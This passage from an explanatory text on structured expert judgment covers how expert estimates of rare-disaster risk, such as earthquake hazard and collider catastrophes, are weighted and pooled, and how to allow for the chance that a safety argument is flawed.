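Peer reviewers check the technical content and the procedure. They can follow the project from the start or examine a late draft. The committee recommends early involvement for complex questions because reviewers can correct mistakes before the work is finished, though they lose some independence by taking part.

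### Review and use

In its 1997 review, the National Research Council praised the facilitator's role and the separation of proponents from evaluators. But it doubted that experts can accurately judge what a whole community thinks. It also found that parts of the statistical analysis were more sophisticated than the data warranted, and suggested that combining answers by judgement may be at least as valid as using a formula.

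The National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of that review, proposes showing decision-makers each expert's mean hazard estimate. In the five-expert example, they would see four estimates of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 1,000, and could check whether their decision depended on the fifth expert. The proposal assumes that the experts' current disagreements indicate how the estimate might change in future, and the review acknowledges that all the experts may be wrong.

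US rules require applicants for nuclear sites to address the uncertainty in their design earthquake. About 15 years after the SSHAC report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that many hazard studies had used it as their framework. In 2015 Julian Bommer and colleagues described the first Level 3 study outside North America, for a possible nuclear plant on the South African coast. The region had no recordings of strong shaking, so the analysts took existing ground-motion equations, adjusted them using recordings of weak shaking, and scaled them to cover the remaining uncertainty. The procedure gave them an orderly way to use their judgement, but they could not check the result against local data on strong shaking.

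### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Unlike the SSHAC process, which does not test its evaluators, Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Cooke and two colleagues first proposed it in 1988. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the model was a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

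Each expert answers perhaps ten of these calibration questions, as well as the target questions, whose answers nobody knows. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts how often the true values fell in each interval and writes the shares as s. The mismatch is

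I(s, p) = Σ_i s_i log (s_i / p_i),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the stated probabilities from the observed shares. If the expert's probabilities are right and there are N questions, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score, also called statistical accuracy, is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. A score near zero means that the expert's stated probabilities are hard to reconcile with the answers.

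An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide intervals, so the method also measures information:

Σ_i p_i log (p_i / r_i),

where r_i is the share of the question's whole plausible range that interval i covers. This score is higher when the expert concentrates the probability in a small part of the range. The analyst averages it over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score. Experts then receive weights in proportion to the product.

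Suppose two experts answer ten questions, each with a plausible range of 0 to 100, and give the same percentiles every time.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles given | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.0021 |
| Weight | 99% | 1% |

Expert B is five times as informative, but six of the ten true values fall outside B's 90% intervals. These misses lower the calibration score so much that B's extra information hardly affects B's weight. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score, chosen so that the combined forecast scores best, and give no weight to experts below it.

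With so few questions, a single answer can change a score considerably. If one true value had fallen just below A's 5th percentile instead of just above it, A's calibration would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

### Tests of performance weights

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. They report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. When they used the same questions to set and test the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies.

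It is fairer to set the weights on some of the calibration questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favourable would be about 0.001. The combined score was typically 1.44 times as high with performance weights, compared with 3.36 times when the same questions were used to set the weights and score the forecast. In a study codenamed San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights whatever share of the questions the researchers used to set them.

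Performance weighting had the advantage because its distributions were narrower. On the held-back questions, its forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. An engineer designing against a rare disaster may reasonably prefer the wider, equally weighted distribution. The tests were also small. Seventeen of the studies had ten calibration questions, which left two for each test.

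The decision analyst Robert Clemen questioned performance weights in 2008. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the remaining questions and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which is weak evidence of an advantage. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that Lin and Cheng's scores do not match those from the standard software, and that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights.

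The bias appears in an example with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weight and their average forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails and predicts it from the other nine tosses, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. A left-out head also gets a 32% chance. The product of these probabilities over all ten tosses is about one-hundredth of what a 50% forecast would give.

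The bias is real, but the example also shows that unstable weights make predictions worse even in a fair test. Any nine tosses give one expert at least four times the weight of the other. If the analyst used those weights to predict ten new tosses that came up five heads and five tails, the prediction would give that result at most half the probability that equal weights would.

### Shared reading and group pressure

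Both methods can fail if experts rely on the same literature or influence one another. SSHAC workshops give all the evaluators the same data and arguments, which helps to justify equal weights by making the evaluators equally dependent, but doesn't make them independent. If the errors of ten evaluators have a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent evaluators under the formula for the effective number of models. The classical model doesn't correct for dependence either, because it scores each expert separately. Two experts can do well on the calibration questions and still repeat the same published mistake about the target.

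Budnitz and colleagues recognised that discussion can produce a false consensus, in which strong personalities prevail and the group understates its uncertainty. In the committee's own ground-motion workshops, experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could have only one, yet they assigned very similar weights to the full set. One participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." The discussion had cleared up some misunderstandings, so part of the agreement was probably justified. But group pressure could also have produced some of it, and the experts' weights could not be checked against a later outcome to see whether they had moved closer to the truth.

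Aldama-Bustos and Douglas examined 30 site studies, half of which had followed the SSHAC guidelines. The amount of uncertainty varied less among these studies than among the others, and the SSHAC level made little difference to it. This consistency could reflect anchoring on earlier work or better practice. A small pool of experts would make anchoring more likely, and Bommer wrote in 2012 that a shortage of qualified people might be the field's most serious challenge.

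There is little evidence that interviewing experts in a group makes performance weights less useful. Across their 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found a weak correlation (−0.17) between group interviews and the advantage of performance weights over equal weights on held-back questions, and chance could easily explain it. Because this measure only compares the two weightings, it can't detect an error that the whole group shares.

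### From checkable questions to events without precedent

There is little direct evidence that either method works for events that have not occurred. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts rarely learn the answers to the target questions, which is why they consult experts. The SSHAC committee aimed for estimates that would remain stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared, but a stable estimate can still be wrong.

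Skill carries over between some kinds of question. In a forecasting tournament organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project used past performance to select a small group of forecasters from more than 3,000 people, and his team won. But all the questions were about current events. Evidence from the classical model is less encouraging. When Justin Eggstaff and colleagues split some long sets of calibration questions into parts, the same experts' results sometimes varied widely between parts.

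Ten calibration questions can show that an expert's 90% intervals are far too narrow, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an event the expert gives a 1-in-10,000 chance is really that rare. Checking that would take tens of thousands of comparable cases.

Weighting models also differs from estimating a quantity because an expert has to judge which equation will hold outside the range of the data. Good estimates within that range may not help. California's forecasters faced this problem with the mapping method that had done well on small earthquakes.

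Calibration scores are more useful for detecting overconfidence than for choosing between models. If the true value falls outside an expert's 90% intervals six times in ten, analysts have good reason to distrust that expert's narrow range for an unprecedented event. A good score is much weaker evidence that the expert has picked the right model. Analysts can make the scores more relevant by asking experts about cases where the models disagree. For example, a ground-motion panel could predict the shaking from a recent large earthquake abroad before seeing the recordings. For a kind of disaster that has never happened anywhere, the closest cases analysts can ask about are near misses, and experts may disagree about how those relate to the disaster.

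## Turning a spread of estimates into one probability

After weighting the models, the analyst still has to choose a rule for combining their estimates, and that choice can matter more than the weights. Suppose three equally weighted models give the probability of a disaster as 0.1%, 1% and 50%.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities, as in the mixture formula. Here it gives 17%. The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes sum to one:

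p(y) ∝ p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × … × p_K(y)^w_K.

For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds. The three models' odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 46, a probability of 2.1%. The median of the three estimates is 1%.

| Estimates | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 2.1% | 1% |
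| 0.0001%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30% | 4.3% | 1% |

To bring the linear pool down to 2.1%, the analyst would have to cut the third model's weight from 33% to about 3%. High estimates dominate the linear pool when the others are small, as one of Livermore's ground-motion experts showed. The logarithmic pool is sensitive to estimates near zero, and if one model gives exactly zero, the pool is zero whatever the other models give.

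### Rival models and the law of total probability

If exactly one of the models is right, and the weights are the probabilities of each being right, the law of total probability settles the matter:

P(disaster) = Σ P(model k is right) × P(disaster | model k is right).

This is the linear pool, so the probability has to be 17%. Over many policies that each cover a $100 million loss, an insurer who used 2.1% instead would charge a premium of $2.1 million per policy and pay out an average of $17 million.

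The median has no such derivation. It describes a typical estimate fairly well and protects against a large error in one model. But the median probabilities of all possible outcomes may not add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters each give a different candidate in a three-way election an 80% chance of winning and the other two 10% each. The median for each candidate is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%.

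### Opinions that change with new evidence

One argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same probability whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after updating them on evidence that everyone interprets the same way. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. Suppose everyone agrees that a new observation is ten times as probable if the disaster is coming as if it is not. Bayes' theorem then multiplies each person's odds by ten. Because the weights sum to one, the geometric mean of the odds also rises tenfold, and the pooled probability becomes 18% in either order.

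The linear pool lacks this property if its weights stay fixed. An analyst who averages the three estimates and then updates gets 67%. Updating each estimate first gives 1.0%, 9.2% and 90.9%, which average 34%.

The discrepancy disappears when the weights are probabilities of models, because the observation then changes the weights too. The third model gave the observation a higher probability than the others did, so its weight rises from 33% to 72%, and the linear pool of the updated estimates is again 67%. External Bayesianity is therefore a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool only when the evidence does not change the weights, for example because they measure how much the analyst trusts each person.

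*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes a related advantage of the logarithmic pool. Ruling out some of the possible outcomes before pooling gives the same relative probabilities for the rest as ruling them out afterward.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests the logarithmic pool for experts who have read the same articles and reached different conclusions, and other rules for experts with independent evidence. Suppose two doctors each give a patient a 10% chance of having a disease, then run separate tests and raise their estimates to 30%. If the tests are independent, each result multiplies the odds by about 3.9, and together they raise the probability to 62%. The linear and logarithmic pools would both leave it at 30%.

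Some forecasters allow for separate evidence by pushing the pooled odds further from even. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post, describes an estimator that raises the geometric mean of the odds to a power fitted to data, with best values between 1.161 and 3.921. Applied to odds of 1 to 46, the lower value gives a probability of 1.2% and the higher one about 3 in 10 million, so a power fitted to ordinary forecasting questions is a poor guide to a rare disaster. The adjustment also treats 50% as the starting point, so it would lower the doctors' 30% instead of raising it.

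A fuller solution is for one decision-maker to treat everyone's estimates as data and update on them. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) notes that this requires a joint distribution over everyone else's opinions, including how they depend on one another. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the approach as natural but hard to apply, and computationally intractable in its general form.

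### Why no rule has every desirable property

The logarithmic pool also has a serious weakness, because its result can depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose two engineers each put the chance that a dam will fail at 21%. One attributes 20 percentage points to floods and 1 to earthquakes, and the other does the reverse. The linear pool gives each cause 10.5%, for a total of 21%. The logarithmic pool of the three outcomes (flood failure, earthquake failure and no failure) gives each cause 5.1%, for a total of 10%. If the analyst pools only the engineers' estimates of failure from any cause, the logarithmic pool gives 21%.

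The linear pool satisfies marginalisation, which means that adding up the causes before or after pooling gives the same result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no pooling formula can both satisfy marginalisation and be externally Bayesian.

The impossibility follows from two theorems that Christian Genest published in 1984. Both assume unanimity, meaning that if everyone holds the same distribution, the pool returns it. A rule that also satisfies marginalisation must be a linear pool, and one that is also externally Bayesian must be a logarithmic pool. With three or more outcomes, the two pools agree in every case only if one person has all the weight. A rule with all three properties must therefore copy one person's opinion.

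Some statisticians think this matters less than it seems. Dennis Lindley, and Genest with James Zidek, argued that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, so it need not behave as one person's beliefs should. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) goes further and denies that marginalisation is a virtue. In its example, a man who does not know where Richard Nixon lives asks two professors for joint probabilities of Nixon's state of residence and whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial option seriously, the man should ignore that professor's view of the residence as well. If he had asked only about the residence, he would have had no reason to ignore that professor, so a rule that gives the same probabilities for the residence in both cases wastes information.

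That objection concerns how the analyst chooses the weights. The problem with the dam remains, where both engineers may be equally competent. Without marginalisation, the estimated risk of a disaster can depend on how finely someone divided its causes.

### Mean hazard or percentiles

Earthquake engineers argued in 2005 about which figure to take from a logic tree. In *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro held that if a decision needs a single figure, the mean is always preferable to a percentile (also called a fractile). They argued that the mean fits modern interpretations of probability and precedents in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Musson (2005) also favoured the mean in *Against fractiles*. According to Marzocchi and colleagues, supporters of the mean object that percentiles discard the tree's probabilistic meaning. Norman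 Abrahamson and Julian Bommer instead described the hazard by the percentiles of the branches' results.

One argument for percentiles is that the mean does not correspond to a fixed level of confidence. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas note that the mean hazard curve is often close to the median for relatively frequent shaking but rises to higher percentiles, such as the 84th, for very rare shaking. In the earlier tree with four end branches, the highest branch pulls the mean above the 84th percentile. A single unlikely branch could then determine how much an owner has to spend on strengthening a plant.

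The practical difference is usually modest. Across the 30 site studies, the mean level of shaking was mostly between 1.0 and 1.5 times the median, with a cluster around 1.2. A few studies had ratios two or three times higher than that. The corresponding frequency ratios are larger. If doubling the shaking cuts its frequency to a quarter, a shaking ratio of 1.2 means a frequency ratio of 1.44.

The National Research Council pointed out a different defect in percentiles. An analyst can treat earthquakes as random across a region, or describe individual faults whose number, position and state of stress are uncertain. Both descriptions can give about the same mean hazard, but the fault-based description has far more epistemic uncertainty, so its percentiles are much further apart.

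Suppose one analyst gives damaging shaking a 1% chance each year. Another thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault is active, in which case the yearly chance is 10%, and that otherwise it is zero. Both have a mean of 1%. The first analyst's 84th and 95th percentiles are both 1%, while the second's are zero and 10%. A regulator who set a limit on the 84th percentile would treat the second analyst's site as free of risk.

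A percentile depends on the same weights as the mean, so doubts about the weights affect both. If those weights are probabilities, the mean is the right figure for expected losses. A percentile suits a requirement such as being 84% confident that the true frequency is below a limit. Marzocchi and colleagues don't rank the mean above the median or the mode as a single summary of the distribution. That is reasonable for describing the spread, but the choice among the three matters when someone has to bet or pay for damage.

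ONR, the British nuclear regulator, asks for the mean and at least the 5th, 16th, 50th, 84th and 95th percentiles of the hazard, for yearly frequencies as low as 1 in 10 million. One reason is that analysts need the whole distribution to estimate the risk of an accident at the plant.

### Averaging before or after multiplication

Many risk estimates multiply the probabilities of several steps, each conditional on the ones before it. If X and Y are the uncertain probabilities of two steps, then

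mean(XY) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + covariance(X, Y).

The covariance is zero if the uncertainties about the two steps are independent. It is positive if the models that give a high probability to one step also tend to give a high probability to the other.

Suppose one model gives both steps a probability of 10%, another gives both 90%, and the models have equal weights. Averaging each step first gives 50% and 50%, and their product is 25%. Multiplying within each model first gives 1% and 81%, whose average is 41%. The covariance accounts for the difference of 16 points. With more steps on which the models disagree in the same way, the gap becomes enormous:

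| Number of steps | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply within each model, then average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

Averaging first can also overstate the risk. If one model gives the two steps probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the other gives them 90% and 10%, each model's final probability is 9%, but averaging first gives 50% for each step and 25% overall.

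If the models are complete rival accounts and one of them is right, the analyst should average their final answers, by the law of total probability, so 41% is correct in the first example. If doubt about one step is independent of doubt about the other, 25% is correct, because the analyst should also include the two mixed cases, in which one step has a probability of 10% and the other 90%. The four cases give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, which average 25%.

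A shared assumption often raises or lowers the probabilities of several steps together. For example, a model that assumes a chemical plant is poorly managed would give high probabilities both to a leak and to a failure to contain it. Averaging the probability of each step separately discards that connection.

The logarithmic pool has the same difficulty. In the example with 10% and 90%, pooling each step and multiplying gives 25%, while pooling the final answers of 1% and 81% gives 17%.

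Starting with the steps can still make sense when different people know about different steps, as geologists know about earthquake rates and structural engineers about buildings. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, propose pooling the probabilities of basic events first and letting these constrain the probabilities of events derived from them. But the pooled step probabilities may leave a wide range for the final answer. If two events each have a probability of 50%, the probability that both happen can be anything from zero to 50%. Multiplying the two to get 25% assumes that the events are independent, which the pooled probabilities do not establish.

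### What a single number leaves out

Even a correctly calculated mean hides how much it would be worth to find out which model is right. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 million and a measure costing $10 million would prevent it. At 17%, the measure is worth buying. But if the analyst could first learn which of the three models was right, the owner would buy protection only under the 50% model. The expected cost would be

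($0.1 million + $1 million + $10 million) / 3 = $3.7 million.

Finding out would therefore be worth up to $6.3 million.

Lohn cites a study in which a group of "skeptics" put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%. With equal weights, the linear pool is about 13% and the logarithmic pool is 1.8%. A reader given only a pooled figure would not know that the groups differ by a factor of 250, or why. The concerned group was influenced by cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The groups also differed over how much to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Lohn proposes separate measures of belief and plausibility to show how much of such a disagreement comes from ignorance.

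The analyst can instead report the full distribution. This is informative for a logic tree with thousands of branches, but three models give only three points. A smooth curve drawn through them would depend mostly on the analyst's choice of shape, as with the Beta distribution fitted to the four-branch tree.

With few models, it is clearer to report each model's estimate by name, with the assumption that separates it from the others. For earthquake hazard, ONR similarly asks analysts to plot the mean curve next to the curves produced by giving all the weight to a single branch, such as one ground-motion model. An engineer can then see which assumption affects the result most.

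A range lets readers choose whichever end suits them, and it makes a poorly supported model look as important as a well-supported one. Listing the weights beside the estimates reduces these problems. A reader who would give the 50% model a weight of 10% and split the rest equally between the other two can then recalculate the linear pool as 5.5%.

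## Allowing for the chance that all the models are wrong

A weighted average of several estimates lies between the lowest and the highest. If every model contains a serious mistake, or nobody has thought of the right one, the true risk may lie outside that range. An analyst can allow for this by estimating the chance that the whole analysis is wrong and how likely the disaster would be in that case.

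### One in a billion becomes one in a million

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the calculation. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the law of total probability gives

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report provides only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The analyst also needs P(not A), the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the fallback probability P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument has such a flaw.

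Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw also at one in a thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a lower reported figure would hardly help. Even if the report had concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, the total would still be one in a million. If the catastrophe did happen, the probability that the argument had been flawed would be 99.9%.

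Ord and colleagues consider one in a thousand an optimistic figure for the chance of a flaw, given published estimates of how many scientific papers should be retracted.

### Two particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) smashes atomic nuclei together. Before it started, some people feared that it might produce strangelets, clumps of hypothetical matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. They relied on the fact that cosmic rays have been colliding in space for billions of years without destroying the stars.

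The analysis takes about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues write that this would easily overshadow the risk estimate, but whether it does also depends on the fallback probability. With a 0.3% chance of a flaw, the second term exceeds 2 in a billion only if the fallback probability is above about 1 in 1.5 million.

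In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is not sufficient evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit. An argument can be flawed and its conclusion still be true, so the chance of a flaw is not itself an estimate of the risk.

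For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), run by the laboratory CERN near Geneva, the main worry was that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be below

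1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The second term alone must be below that limit. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety case, the fallback probability must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴, or 0.15%. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, it must be below 0.015%. Ord and colleagues stress that the numbers are only illustrative. They say it would be overly bold to assume a fallback probability below 0.15% without a substantive argument, but they do not claim that it is above 0.15%.

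The history of the LHC's safety case suggests that 1 in 10,000 was too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. A 2003 CERN report then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate almost at once, but a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. CERN commissioned a new analysis, which appeared in 2008.

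Johnson, a legal scholar, takes error rates of one in 10 and one in 100 from other fields and treats them as rough upper limits on the risk. This amounts to setting the fallback probability at 100%, which is a valid worst case. But even the one-in-100 rate implies up to 65 million expected deaths, and almost any experiment with an imaginable route to global disaster would fail such a test.

### Theory, model and calculation

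To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. For the risk of an asteroid impact, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies that theory to particular bodies, with their positions and masses, and leaves out whatever the analyst thinks unimportant. The calculation works out the result. Newton's theory is not exactly correct, so they ask only that the theory and the model be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculation is correct, then

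P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

The formula assumes that errors in the calculation are unrelated to the quality of the theory and the model. Suppose the probabilities for the theory, the model and the calculation are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%. Their product is 98.8%, so the chance of a flaw is 1.2%. Most of that chance comes from the model, so checking the arithmetic again would reduce it very little.

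Serious errors have occurred in all three parts:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay warms it from within.
- **Model:** the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7.
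- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Structural uncertainty covers the first two kinds of error. The third is neither structural nor parameter uncertainty, because an analyst can choose the right equations and parameter values and still get the wrong answer.

A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that it has no sound support. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. With a fallback probability of 1 in 1,000, the second term falls from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that would undermine both arguments, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the arguments were independent.

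In their 2008 analysis of black holes, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used several lines of argument in this way. Several physical theories imply that small black holes evaporate. If those theories are wrong, cosmic rays should also have produced stable black holes, and the Earth could have survived these only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. If that is wrong too, a black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or grow so fast that dense stars such as white dwarfs would not have lasted as long as astronomers observe. Each argument matters only if the earlier ones fail. The arguments are not fully independent, since the same two physicists made all of them. Johnson also notes that the group that used the paper to assure the public of the LHC's safety consisted of five CERN physicists.

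### When the reported risk is moderate

The correction raised the risk in these cases because the reported figures were so low that almost any fallback would be higher. Rearranging the formula shows what happens in general:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

Correcting for the chance that a model is wrong raises the estimate if the fallback estimate is above the model's figure and lowers it if the fallback is below. For example, if a model gives a 5% risk and has a 30% chance of being wrong, any fallback above 5% raises the estimate.

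| Fallback probability | Contribution of the model | Contribution of the fallback | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 12.5% |

Doubt about a model is not in itself a reason to think that the risk is higher. Allowing for error usually lowers a very high estimate. If a model gives 95%, has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the fallback estimate is 50%, the total is 81.5%. If the model instead gives 5%, with the same chance of being wrong and a fallback of 30%, the total rises to 12.5%. The fallback then contributes 72% of the total, so most of the estimate comes from a number that has no support from the model.

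### Choosing the fallback probability

The fallback can come from a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes are known. If an engineer's model of a particular dam may be wrong, the failure rate of dams of the same type and age is a reasonable substitute. For a new kind of risk, it is unclear which cases are similar. The formula also uses the risk given that the argument is flawed, so the ideal class would be safety arguments that later proved faulty. That class includes the RHIC analysis, after which no disaster followed, and the analysis for Castle Bravo, a nuclear test whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A handful of such cases cannot establish a rate, and people are more likely to discover a flaw after something has gone wrong.

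An older or simpler model can also supply the figure if it doesn't depend on the part that failed. A rough hand calculation is a good fallback if the code might contain an error, but a simpler model built on the same theory doesn't help if the theory might be wrong.

Experts can estimate the fallback directly, but it is hard to estimate the risk given an unspecified mistake. Dividing the chance of error by type makes the judgement easier to discuss. In the 5% example, suppose 10 of the 30 percentage points cover a calculation error, in which case the experts would still expect a risk of about 5%. The other 20 cover a missing causal step, which they think would mean a risk of 30%. The total is then 3.5% + 0.5% + 6.0%, or 10%. There may still be no outcomes to check this judgement against.

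An analyst with no idea what fallback probability to use might choose an ignorance prior, such as 50% for an event that either happens or does not. In the 5% example, that gives a total of 18.5%. But the analyst could also list three outcomes (no disaster, disaster by one route and disaster by another) and give each a third. The fallback would then be 67% and the total 23.5%. A flat prior on the yearly rate is also far from neutral about rare events. After thirty years without a disaster, the rule used earlier for the coin gives (0 + 1)/(30 + 2), or 3.1%, for the next year, three times the figure from the riskier of the two disaster models.

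When these sources disagree, showing the total for each is more honest than averaging them into one fallback. In the 5% example, each percentage point added to the fallback raises the total by 0.3 points, so readers can easily substitute their own figure.

### Why "none of the above" has no likelihood

Bayesian model averaging cannot learn the chance that every model is wrong. The analyst can add "none of the above" to the list and give it a prior probability, but Bayes' theorem cannot update that probability, because "none of the above" has no likelihood of its own. In a discussion published in 1962, which Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested completing any list with "something else". George Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody can say, because "something else" does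 not describe how the penny behaves.

Suppose the two disaster models, with annual risks of 0.1% and 1%, each start with 45% of the probability, and "something else" has the other 10%. Three disasters then occur in thirty years. The probability of that record is about 0.3% under the riskier model and 0.0004% under the safer one. The posterior probability of "something else" rises to 88% if we assume it gave the record a probability of 10%, but falls to 7% if we assume 0.1%. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

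Fitelson and Thomason (2008) argue in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* that it is also unsafe to ignore alternatives merely because they seem implausible. In this example, an unlisted theory with a prior of 1% would have a higher posterior probability than the two listed models combined if it gave the record a probability of 20%.

Dennis Lindley answered in the 1962 discussion that every posterior probability is conditional on the hypotheses considered so far, and that analysts can add new ones later. This is a sound way to compare the listed models, and the riskier one is favoured by about 780 to one whatever "something else" may be. But Barnard objected that someone who has to act wants an unconditional probability, and that a probability of one third calculated from one list is not comparable with one third calculated from another list. Egon Pearson joked that statisticians know at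 the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

A record of three disasters in thirty years would be surprising under both listed models. That is a good reason to look for a third model, but it doesn't show what probability to give that model.

### Regress, prohibition and double counting

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument may be flawed. They suppose, pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value after all. In the first example, the estimate becomes

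0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the reported figure. They conclude that serious doubt about the method should change its results by no more than a factor of ten. That is true of doubt about whether to make the correction at all, but not of doubt about its inputs. If the fallback were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be 2 in a billion, about 500 times lower.

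Several independent arguments can together reduce the chance that they are all wrong until it is acceptably small for the stakes. This is one reply to the worry that no activity could be shown to be safe because no argument is ever certain.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not prohibit everything, even though nobody can prove that an act such as dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. There is no plausible mechanism by which it would, they say, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel out. Some physicists used a similar example to make fun of the LHC's critics. Nima Arkani-Hamed said there was a minuscule chance that the collider would make dragons that might eat people. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics had a specific mechanism that followed from published physics.

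Symmetry also explains why some tiny probabilities are trustworthy. A ticket in a ten-million-ticket lottery has a one in ten million chance of winning. The draw may be rigged, but without further information a rigged draw is no more likely to favour this ticket than any other. The fallback probability, which applies if the model is wrong, is therefore also one in ten million, and correcting for that possibility leaves the estimate unchanged.

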